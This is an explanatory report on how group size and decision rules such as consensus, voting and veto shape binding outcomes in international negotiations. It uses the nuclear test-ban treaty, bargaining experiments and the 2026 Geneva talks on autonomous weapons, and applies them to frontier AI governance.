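# Group size, executive formats and binding decisions in international negotiations on frontier AI

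## How international bodies decide, and what makes a decision binding

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Governments discuss rules for it in bodies ranging from two-state dialogues and the G7 group of rich democracies to treaty conferences with a hundred or more delegations and the United Nations General Assembly, which has 193 members. Some of these bodies adopt a decision when nobody objects, some vote, and some let a small group act for the rest. Size, membership and decision rule all affect whether the talks end in a binding decision, which creates a legal obligation for those it covers, or in a declaration that governments can ignore without breaking any law.

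An international document's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. That depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists the 1992 Rio Declaration as a text that states did not intend to be binding, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong as a binding treaty. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the standard rulebook for treaties between states, a treaty in force binds its parties and creates no obligations for other states unless they consent.

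### From mandate to entry into force

An international body can agree on a text that binds nobody. For example, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear explosions, has passed every stage of treaty-making except the last, entry into force.

Negotiators first need a mandate, an instruction about what to negotiate. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where governments worked on the nuclear test ban, decides by consensus, which means a proposal passes if no participant formally objects. Any member could therefore delay the start of negotiations. According to the *History of the Treaty* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Conference set up a subsidiary body on a test ban only in 1982, and its members then disagreed about the mandate for years. Substantive negotiations began in January 1994.

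Negotiators put brackets around any words that somebody disputes. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, counted 1,200 brackets in the draft in January 1996. Individual ambassadors took charge of single parts of the text, with an Australian handling the monitoring network and a Moroccan the future organisation. The committee's chair, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, steered delegates towards a few key issues, starting with on-site inspections, and presented a complete draft in June. Writing the clean text gives a chair a good deal of power, because the chair chooses how to settle the remaining disputes, but the chair cannot make anyone accept the result.

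Adoption fixes the wording of a text, and it is usually what people mean when they say that a body "agreed". By default, the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every state that took part in drawing up the text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text, or decide by the same majority to apply a different rule. The Conference on Disarmament needed consensus. An overwhelming majority of its members supported Ramaker's draft, but India's objection alone kept the Conference from adopting it or sending it on to New York. Indian diplomats objected mainly that the text set no deadline for the nuclear powers to disarm and that, in their view, its entry-into-force clause was contrary to customary law.

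Australia then bypassed the Conference by submitting an identical text to the General Assembly, which can decide by vote. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, with 158 states in favour, 3 against and 5 abstaining (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996).

Two weeks later the treaty opened for signature, and 71 states signed on the first day. Signature alone can bind a state if the parties want it to, and governments often do this for routine two-party deals. For larger treaties they usually sign subject to ratification. A state that has signed on those terms has not yet consented to be bound, but it has promised to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, as the United Nations Treaty Collection explains.

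Ratification expresses a state's consent to be bound, and the interval before it gives the government time to win approval at home. During that interval, the power to stop the treaty passes from diplomats to domestic institutions. The United States signed the test ban on the first day it was open for signature. The Senate refused its consent on 13 October 1999, as the Arms Control Association recounts, and the country has still not ratified. A state can also withdraw its consent, as Russia did when it revoked its ratification in 2023.

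The last step is entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding. Most multilateral treaties require a fixed number of ratifications. The test ban treaty instead lists 44 states by name, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the talks, and it takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies. By the end of August 2026 the treaty had 179 ratifications, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Nine of the 44 had still not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Each of the nine can keep the treaty from taking effect for everybody by not ratifying, without giving a reason. India kept this power even though it lost in the General Assembly.

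The treaty has achieved something even without entering into force. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the organisation preparing for its entry into force had 293 certified monitoring stations and 325 staff at the end of 2025. Countries have carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in three decades, after some 2,000 in the half-century before. It is unclear how much of that drop is due to the treaty, since the United States gave up full-scale testing by law in 1992, four years before it signed. Thirty years on, the treaty's ban is still not legally binding, and the on-site inspections that would come with it cannot take place.

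### Five decision rules

In that account, most of the power to block decisions comes from decision rules, whose names are easy to confuse. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a useful comparison because it uses four of the five main rules within one treaty system. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026), written for the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, describes the WTO's consensus, majority and unanimity rules. The fourth, the reverse vote, comes from the WTO's rules on settling disputes.

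| Rule | When a proposal passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No participant formally objects; nobody votes | WTO ministers may add an agreement among only some members to the WTO treaty "exclusively by consensus" |
| Unanimity | Every member says yes | An amendment to the WTO's consensus rule takes effect only after every member accepts it |
| Qualified majority | A set share above one half votes yes | Three-fourths of WTO members can adopt an official interpretation of the treaty |
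| Veto | No member with special blocking power votes no | One permanent member of the UN Security Council can stop a resolution that the other fourteen members support |
| Reverse vote | Automatically, unless members vote to stop it | A WTO panel's ruling on a trade dispute stands unless members decide by consensus to reject it |

People often confuse consensus with unanimity. A state that is absent, silent or merely reluctant prevents unanimity but not consensus. The procedure for amending the WTO's consensus rule uses both. Ministers first seek consensus on sending the amendment to members for acceptance. If they have not reached it after ninety days, a two-thirds majority can send it anyway. Naidu notes that submission and entry into force "are separate steps". The amendment takes effect only when every member has accepted it, which may never happen.

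The number of votes needed for a majority depends on which states are counted. In the test-ban vote, 161 states voted yes or no, so two-thirds was 108. Two-thirds of all 185 UN members at the time would have been 124. Under a rule that counts the whole membership, staying away has the same effect as voting no.

The definition of consensus makes the number of objections needed to block it seem clearer than it is. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, gives conflicting examples. In Copenhagen in 2009, six countries objected to the Copenhagen Accord, and the conference could not formally adopt it. A year later in Cancún, the conference president overruled Bolivia's objection, declaring that "one delegation does not have the right to veto". The outcome depended heavily on who presided over the conference.

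Most UN bodies can vote when consensus fails. The climate talks have no such fallback because governments never agreed on a voting rule. The secretariat's draft rules included an ordinary two-thirds vote as a last resort. Before the first conference in 1995, oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought it, with advice from US-based lobbyists linked to fossil-fuel and car companies. By Depledge's account, the lobbyists openly passed notes to delegations during plenary meetings until the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor. Donor countries also helped defeat the rule because they wanted financial decisions made by consensus. Lobbyists with no vote therefore helped choose a decision rule that is still in place three decades later.

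A reserve vote matters even when nobody uses it. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, argues that states bargain "in the shadow of the vote", because delegates can work out who would win and those who would lose have a reason to settle. She also argues that the push for consensus procedures comes from states in the voting minority, whether or not they are powerful, a description that fits the oil exporters well.

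A reverse vote puts the burden on those who want to reject a decision. At the WTO, a panel, normally of three people, issues a ruling, and the members adopt it within 60 days unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject it. The country that won the case is a member and can block the rejection by objecting, so in practice the ruling is adopted unless a party appeals.

### Small groups that decide for the rest

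An executive format is any arrangement in which a small set of states, leaders or experts decides on behalf of a larger group, or before it does. The term covers three quite different kinds of arrangement.

A stand-alone small forum, such as the G7 or a two-state dialogue, does not act for a larger membership. If its members make a binding agreement, it binds only them.

An executive organ is a small elected or appointed council inside a larger treaty body. It can bind the whole membership because every member accepted its powers on joining. The UN Security Council is the best-known example. The WTO's Appellate Body is more judicial, with seven seats for people independent of any government, who hear appeals in groups of three. Under the reverse vote, its rulings stood unless the members agreed by consensus to reject them, but appointments also required consensus. The United States blocked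 new appointments, and in December 2019 the body no longer had the three members it needs to hear a case. A country that can block appointments can therefore stop such a body from working, even if it can't block its decisions.

A drafting group writes the text that a larger body then adopts. It cannot bind anyone, but it influences the outcome because everyone else starts from its wording. The ambassadors who each handled one part of the test ban had this kind of influence.

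One argument for small formats is that they reach consensus more easily. Suppose that each state has an independent chance *p* of objecting to a text. A group of *n* states then reaches consensus with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a hundred, seven states succeed 93% of the time and 193 states about 14% of the time. Bargaining also gets harder as members join, because the number of two-way relationships, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, grows roughly with the square of membership. There are 21 among seven states and 18,528 among 193. Abhinandan Kumar, writing for the Lowy Institute in 2026, makes a similar point with a group of four countries, which contains six such relationships, but says loosely that the number multiplies "exponentially". Small groups can also keep secrets, so negotiators can privately try out concessions that would cause an outcry at home.

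That first calculation depends heavily on the assumption that states object independently. In practice they object in blocs, and those with the most reason to object are often the ones a small forum cannot leave out. Nine states have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which does not confirm it. A test-ban forum of those nine would have been tiny but would have included seven of the nine holdouts. Kumar gives a similar example in a Lowy Institute article, though he uses it to discuss expansion. The foreign ministers of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that has been adding members, met in New Delhi in 2026 and could not issue a joint statement because Iran and the United Arab Emirates disagreed over the conflict in West Asia. Two members on opposite sides would have been enough to prevent a joint statement in a group of any size.

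The main objection to small forums is that they may leave out a state whose conduct matters, and that state is then not bound by what the forum agrees. Small forums may also lack legitimacy. Kumar contrasts large institutions, which draw legitimacy from broad participation, with small coalitions, which work by exclusion, and governments may well resist rules they did not help write. He adds that small forums have multiplied until their agendas overlap, so states attend more meetings and issue more statements without getting proportionately more done. An executive organ avoids some of these problems because states without a seat on it are still parties to the treaty. But states must first negotiate that treaty, and the negotiation can be blocked at several stages.

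Both sets of arguments describe tendencies, some of which have been tested in laboratory experiments and with statistics on international organisations. For frontier AI, they lead to opposite conclusions. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable models, so a very small group could include the governments that matter most today. But those companies are mostly private and a treaty binds states, so a government has to turn its obligations into domestic law before they apply to a developer. Speed is also a difficulty, because developers replace their best models within months, whereas Indonesia, one of the 35 listed states that did ratify the test ban, took more than fifteen years to do so.

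Parties also need a way to check compliance. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and a network with host sites in 89 countries monitors for the tremors. A data centre training a new model, by contrast, looks from the outside much like one serving customers, so inspectors would probably need access to buildings, chips or company records. Some of those may be in countries that were not part of the small group that negotiated the agreement.

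## What experiments and cross-organisation studies show about size and voting rules

If states decide independently, all *n* members accept a text with probability *p*^*n*, where *p* now stands for each member's chance of accepting. In a body of 193, a 1% chance of objecting is therefore enough to block most texts, and the odds worsen quickly as objections become more common. An acceptance rate of 95% is realistic for a popular text. In the General Assembly, 158 of the 166 states that voted or abstained on the test ban voted for it.

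| Members | Chance that all accept if each is 95% likely to | Acceptance rate each member needs for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 71% |
| 7 | 70% | 91% |
| 35 | 17% | 98% |
| 128 | 0.14% | 99.5% |
| 193 | 0.005% | 99.6% |

At 95%, two states fail to agree one time in ten, while 193 states succeed about once in 20,000 attempts.

Majority voting can reverse the effect of size. If each member is 60% likely to accept, a simple majority passes the text 71% of the time in a body of seven and almost always in a body of 193. But if the rule requires two-thirds, seven members pass it 42% of the time and 193 members only about 3%. In a large body the share of yes votes ends up close to 60%, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the threshold is above or below that share.

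Some treaties have almost universal membership, so the unanimity figures for large bodies are clearly too low. One reason is that states can act in blocs. If the 193 states formed ten blocs, each 95% likely to accept, the chance of agreement would be 60%. Drafters also rewrite a text until objections fall away, which raises *p* during the talks. However, a larger body is more likely to include a state that will refuse any version, and one such state reduces the chance of unanimous agreement to zero. The chance of agreement therefore depends on how *p* changes when a group grows or changes its voting rule, which economists can measure in a laboratory.

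### Bargaining in groups of three and seven

In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), 101 Oxford students divided money in groups of three, which started with £20, or seven, which started with £50. Half the groups needed a majority to agree on a division and half needed every vote. Every player proposed a division and voted on all the proposals, and a computer then picked one proposal at random to count. If it had enough votes, the players got the shares it gave them. If not, the pot halved and they tried again, until less than £2 remained and everybody got nothing. Each student played fifteen times, with new partners each time, and was paid for one of those games.

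Standard game theory predicts that the first proposal will pass here, because the proposer should offer each person whose vote is needed just enough that they would gain nothing by refusing. In practice, many first proposals failed. The table compares the observed pass rates with those expected if the other players had voted independently, assuming that proposers always backed their own proposals.

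| Rule and group size | Other players who voted yes | Pass rate if votes were independent | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 3 | 67% | 89% | 88% |
| Majority, 7 | 59% | 81% | 75% |
| Unanimity, 3 | 84% | 71% | 74% |
| Unanimity, 7 | 91% | 57% | 67% |

Larger groups did worse under both rules, and unanimity did worse at both sizes. But the penalty for size was much smaller than the simple model implies. If players in groups of seven had accepted proposals at the 84% rate seen in groups of three, proposers would have won all six votes they needed for unanimity only 35% of the time (0.84^6). They actually won them 67% of the time. Members of the larger groups accepted proposals more often and tended to vote the same way, presumably because a fair offer pleased everyone while a greedy one annoyed several people at once.

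Hard bargaining doesn't seem to explain the failures. In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that unanimity encourages people to hold out, since each member can demand concessions for a vote the group needs. Under majority rule a tough bargainer risks being left out of the winning coalition. Miller and Vanberg expected people to bargain harder under unanimity and in larger groups, but once they allowed for what each player was offered, neither group size nor the voting rule made people more likely to vote no. Among players offered something less than an equal share under unanimity, 57% accepted in groups of three and 75% in groups of seven.

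Instead, proposers in larger groups asked for more relative to an equal share. Under unanimity, they asked on average for 1.07 times an equal share in groups of three and 1.28 times in groups of seven. Under majority rule, the figures were 1.21 and 1.75. Many players rejected anything below an equal share, so greedier proposals met more refusals, and in a larger group more people had to accept. For a treaty conference, this suggests that the behaviour of whoever drafts the text matters.

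The evidence on toughness in very small groups is more mixed. An earlier experiment by Miller and Vanberg, *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, used only groups of three and a pot that shrank by 10% after each failure to agree, and individuals did reject offers more often under unanimity. The later experiment also found some of this in groups of three, but only for low offers. Buchanan and Tullock had also expected unanimity to become relatively more costly as groups grew, but in the later experiment the gap between the two rules narrowed from 14 percentage points to 8. This could be chance, because that experiment had only eight sessions. When the analysis allows for players in the same session influencing one another, the size effect holds but the unanimity effect is significant only at the 10% level.

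Another reason to be careful about the finding on toughness is that these players all knew how much money was at stake and what failure would cost everyone, whereas governments usually don't know how well the others could live without a deal. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) analyses a three-person game in which the two responders to a proposal have secret fallback payoffs. In theory, the proposer has to offer responders more under unanimity, because each wants to appear to have a good alternative, and delay and disagreement become more likely. A state that believes it is ahead in some technology, and doesn't want to reveal by how much, is in a similar position to those responders.

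### When a quick agreement is the worse one

In these games delay only destroys money, so the rule that settles faster is bound to look better. International talks can be different, because a body that accepts a weak text now may give up the chance of a stronger one. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2023) reports an experiment in which the budget could grow if a group waited. In San Diego, 288 undergraduates were put into groups of three with $24 to divide. After each round without agreement, there was a 20% chance that the game would end and everyone would get nothing. Otherwise the group played another round, with equal odds that the budget would be $24 or a larger sum, which was $48 in one version and $96 in another. Players could chat before each proposal.

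In the $48 version, players should in theory wait for the larger budget under unanimity but not under majority rule. A group that turns down every $24 budget and holds out for $48 can expect $32 on average, after allowing for the risk that the game ends first. Each player's share is $10.67, so nobody should vote for less. Under unanimity, a player proposing to divide the $24 has to give $10.67 to each of the other two, which leaves only $2.67, so the proposer would rather wait too. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote and keeps $13.33 after paying for it. Two players therefore split the small budget and the third gets nothing. The risk of being left out next time gives players a reason to accept now. In the $96 version, waiting is worth $64 on average, and players should in theory wait under both rules.

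The students behaved roughly as the theory predicted. In the $48 version, groups passed up the small budget 80% of the time under unanimity and 54% under majority rule. In the $96 version, they did so 95% and 73% of the time, although the theory predicted no difference there. In that version, 74% of the small-budget proposals that unanimity groups rejected failed because of a single vote, so one person's refusal usually benefited the rest of the group.

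Groups in the $96 version earned an average of $56.25 under unanimity and $47.13 under majority rule, but in the $48 version they earned about $26 under both rules. The unanimity groups in the $48 version had worse luck with games ending at random, which offset the gains from their patience. When the budget stayed fixed at $24, 26% of proposals failed under unanimity and 8% under majority rule, in line with Miller and Vanberg's findings.

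So these experiments support majority voting only if delay is harmful. For frontier AI it probably is, given how fast developers replace their models. But a majority that adopts a weak rule early may find it hard to reopen. Agranov and colleagues tested only groups of three and point out that larger committees might have coordination problems that small ones avoid, so their result is not an argument for unanimity among 193 states.

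### Thirty organisations over three decades

Real organisations are larger than any laboratory group, and they record their decisions. One study counts the decisions made by the main decision-making bodies of 30 international organisations from 1980 to 2011. It compares each body's output with its own past, because raw totals would be a poor measure of how well the bodies work. The EU adopts several hundred decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen, mostly because the EU has more to decide. On the study's short-run scale, a score of 1 means that a body's output matched its level in the previous three years. A second scale compares output with the average of all earlier years.

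Organisations that made more use of majority voting increased their output more in the long run. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of the sample was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-run output score. After the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting in the EU in 2009, the statistical model predicted a gain of 0.05, and the EU's actual score rose by 0.04, or about 120 decisions. The effect is less certain than this match suggests, because it loses statistical significance when the analysis leaves out adjustments for individual years or for individual organisations. In the short run, more majority voting helped bodies that already voted a good deal, but not those that had worked mainly by consensus.

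Delegation, which here means giving authority to bodies independent of governments, such as secretariats and courts, had the opposite association. A similar move up the range of delegation went with a fall in the short-run score from 1.14 to 1.02. One plausible explanation is that governments then spend time and effort supervising the people they have empowered. This finding applies only partly to executive organs, because many of them are councils of states rather than independent secretariats.

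Access for non-state actors, meaning the right to attend, speak or occasionally vote, made no consistent difference by itself. Its effect depended on the voting rule. Moving from low to high access was associated with a fall of 0.17 in the long-run score in organisations with the least majority voting, and a rise of 0.24 in those with the most. A likely reason is that outsiders bring information and draft proposals, which are of little use if one government can block a decision. The lobbyists who helped oil exporters defeat a voting rule at the climate talks were working in a setting with little majority voting, and their access served a few states that wanted to keep their power to block.

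The main models show no clear effect of membership size on output. In one alternative version of the analysis, a larger membership goes with more output, and in another it goes with less. This is partly because the method compares each organisation with itself over time. It can detect what happens when a body gains or loses members, but it can't show whether a body of seven would decide more than a body of 193.

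Growth in output also leaves out most of what a negotiator would want to know, including how much a decision demands and whether anybody obeys it. A budget resolution counts as much as a new set of binding limits, and a body that puts its work into fewer, better texts appears to be doing worse than one that issues more and more statements. The measure still reflects some real changes. For example, the UN Security Council's output grew in the 1990s, when the great powers vetoed less, and the WTO's fell as its members became deadlocked.

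### From the drafting room to ratification

After negotiators adopt a text, governments must still sign and ratify it. In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz asked whether taking part in the negotiations makes this more likely. They argue that diplomats become attached to a text they helped write and to the bargains they struck with colleagues, and so press their governments to sign. A member of the Swiss team that negotiated the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, recalled how much it mattered to get Swiss wording into the chair's draft. Large delegations can also sit in several drafting groups at once.

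Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. They first measured participation by the size of each country's mission to the UN in New York. States with 19 representatives there signed treaties at 1.14 to 1.37 times the rate of states with two, depending on which other factors the model included. Mission size is a crude measure because it tracks national power closely. For 13 prominent treaties, they therefore counted the delegates each state sent to the talks themselves, a number only weakly related to power. Each extra delegate raised the rate of signing by 1.5% to 5.3%.

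Neither measure had a dependable effect on ratification. One model for the 13 treaties showed a link, but it disappeared with further controls. This was the expected result, because diplomats have little say at that stage. Signing and ratification also diverged after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within three months, signatories to the UN convention against terrorist financing rose from 42 to 131, but ratification was slow in many of those countries.

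This suggests that small drafting groups have a modest drawback, since governments left out of them may be slower to sign. Even that goes a little beyond the evidence, because Elsig and Milewicz measured the size of delegations and had no data on who drafted the text, and a government that already means to sign may well send more people.

A treaty's requirements also matter at ratification. Many international relations scholars assume that "deeper" treaties, those that require more, attract fewer countries. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested this using the number of countries that had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. They coded each text for the presence of certain features and estimated each feature's effect separately.

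Specific numerical targets cut ratifications by 30%. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Provisions for settling disputes raised ratifications by 29%, and assistance open to all members raised them by 79%. Treaties with assistance aimed at developing countries had more than seven times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties without it. That last figure probably overstates the effect, because negotiators tend to include such assistance in treaties that need the whole world to join. A positive effect is still believable. By the cut-off date, 164 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which has demanding targets and a fund for poorer members.

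Bernauer and colleagues also tested whether countries prefer treaties whose top body decides by unanimity, which gives each of them a veto. The voting rule made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for proposals to let a treaty body decide by majority, but a null result across a mixed set of environmental treaties doesn't show that governments would accept majority voting as readily on matters of their own security.

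The finding on monitoring should be treated with even more caution as evidence that inspections would not deter states from joining an arms control treaty. The coding records only whether a treaty has a monitoring provision, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that many of these provisions may be weak. Their sample also contains only concluded treaties, so it would leave out any talks that collapsed because states refused real inspections.

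### From student bargaining to arms control

In both sets of experiments, the majority's decision bound the minority. Outvoted players in Oxford got whatever the others left them, often nothing, and couldn't withdraw. But a state outvoted at a treaty conference can decline to join, as India did with the test ban. For arms control, the advantage that majority rule showed in the laboratory therefore applies to adopting a treaty but not to ratifying it.

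Money is also easy to divide. Under unanimity, players usually agreed on a nearly equal split, which everyone could see was fair. A ban on testing weapons or a limit on training frontier AI models can't be split equally, because most of the burden falls on the few countries able to do these things. Negotiators can sometimes offset an unequal burden with payments or technology, as the ozone fund did. But a government that thinks its survival depends on a weapon may refuse any compensation, however well the treaty is drafted and whatever the size of the group.

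The computer also paid out whatever the students agreed, so nobody could cheat, and nobody had to ask for inspections or worry about what inspectors might see. That worry causes much of the trouble in arms control, and the experiments leave it out. Their lesson about drafting is more transferable. As groups grew, people became readier to accept an offer and proposers became greedier, and there is no obvious reason why only students would behave this way. Diplomats, however, act on instructions from their capitals and may have less freedom to accommodate others.

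Counts of resolutions are a worse fit. They work for organisations that make many decisions every year, because a change in the rules can then show up in the totals. Arms control produces a major treaty perhaps once a decade, and almost all the value lies in that one text. A disarmament forum that adopted its agenda and annual report every year, but never a treaty, would consistently score 1.

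## The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva: 128 states under consensus

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) comes close to being such a forum. This 1980 treaty covers weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. States add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The 128 parties decide by consensus. They have restricted no new type of weapon since the 1990s, though in 2003 they added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

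Since 2014 the parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems, which campaigners call killer robots. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Not all of these weapons use AI, as the Turkish broadcaster A News points out. The talks do not deal with frontier AI models, but they show how a body of 128 states handles a fast-moving technology when any one of them can object.

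### From expert meetings to an agreed text

After three informal meetings of experts, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group is open to every party, also works by consensus, and can only make recommendations to the parties, so it is not an executive organ.

At the convention's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, a majority of parties wanted to start negotiating binding rules. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The United States instead proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal won little support. The parties settled for ten days of meetings in 2022 on "possible measures".

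In 2023 they gave the group a more definite task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so a government that opposed a treaty could work on the text without conceding that there should be one. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argued in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that supporters of the long mandate, which ran to 2026, hoped to keep the subject out of the General Assembly, where military powers have no veto.

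Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put forward a single draft in 2024 and kept revising it during the talks. He counts 30 days of formal meetings over three years, along with many informal consultations, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that supported using the draft as the basis of a treaty. By August 2026 there were more than 70, including 66 parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

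The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The agreed elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirm that international humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to it. They call for enough human judgement and control to comply with that law, and cover ways to reduce risk and hold people responsible.

Delegations were still discussing the definition on the last day. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, In den Bosch read an interpretation into the record before the group adopted the text. Under that interpretation, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a broad category, which he distinguished from an attack on a particular formation that people have selected.

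Turkey set out its conditions for joining the consensus at the same session. Its delegate said that wherever the text uses the word "must", it only restates obligations a state already has, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Statements like this make consensus easier, because a government can accept the text and put its own reading on record, but they also make the text less valuable to the other states.

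Other governments regretted what the group had left out. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. Panama said the text lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and did not address ethics. Neither named the states responsible, but the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported.

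### Votes in New York

Most of the same governments also discuss these weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, includes all 193 UN members and decides by vote. In October 2026 it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers.

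The demands in the resolutions have grown over time. The table combines that vote with earlier counts from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, Human Rights Watch and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on governments' views |
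| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | A two-day meeting in New York |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the Geneva elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations |

Support barely changed as the requests became more ambitious, but some governments changed position. India voted against the 2023 text but was not among the five opponents in 2026. The United States was not among the three opponents in 2024 but was among the five in 2026. The committee's figures are provisional because the full Assembly votes again. In 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and the Assembly voted 164 to 6.

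None of these votes creates a legal obligation, and the committee has no say over the Geneva group's future, as Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* explains. The article adds that one reason many military powers want the subject to stay in Geneva is that they can easily block any outcome there that goes against their interests. US attendance fits this explanation. The United States took an active part in the Geneva group in September 2026, but in June it had stayed away from UN talks on military AI that the General Assembly had set up by vote. It objected that letting the UN determine the future of AI violated national sovereignty.

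In October, 92% of the states that voted or abstained were in favour. If each of 128 states independently had a 92% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it about once in 40,000 attempts. The CCW's parties reached consensus twice in 2026, in September and November, because negotiators removed wording that objectors would not accept.

### Five days in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Campaign groups wanted a one-year deadline for a binding protocol. The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding text.

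Before delegates could discuss any of this, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, join the debate. The conference needed consensus to adopt its agenda, so the objection halted proceedings before noon. Six hours later the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, was still trying to resolve the dispute in closed consultations. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

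Russia's delegate promised full and constructive support throughout, and Russia had welcomed the group's report in September. An objection to procedure let Russia use up part of a five-day conference without arguing against a treaty. It was also one of the procedural disputes that kept the parties from carrying out the formal review of the convention for which they had met. The previous year's meeting had already been unusually short, lasting 31 minutes and skipping the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

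The people most affected by the dispute had no vote. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the laws of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and on those that target people. In 2023, the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General called for a treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots keeps a public count of governments' positions, which gives states that want a treaty evidence that they are in the majority. Both organisations need the parties' permission to attend the talks. According to Stop Killer Robots, the conference shut civil society and observers out of many of the discussions. States outside the convention were also excluded, and Egypt's delegation shouted at the president in protest on the last day, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's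 reporting.

The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November with a new mandate for the expert group, covering 2027 and 2028. The group is to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, and it may consider other measures. In 2028 it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a protocol to the convention. According to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*, Thöni said the result could be binding, non-binding or a mixture. He explained that the parties chose the softer "elaborate" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

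Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke in favour of a treaty during the week. Accounts agree that Russia and the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate one. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. American delegates mentioned that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

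The position of some other states is harder to establish. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the opponents of a binding law, but also reports that European and NATO states had expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. France's delegate had said in September that a mandate to negotiate was possible and that France would work with others on whatever could win consensus. Because the talks required consensus, Russia's objection was enough to block a proposal, and other governments that preferred a weak mandate didn't have to say so.

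### A step forward or the lowest common denominator

Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward. Swiss public media called it a minimal consensus, and campaign groups called it the lowest common denominator.

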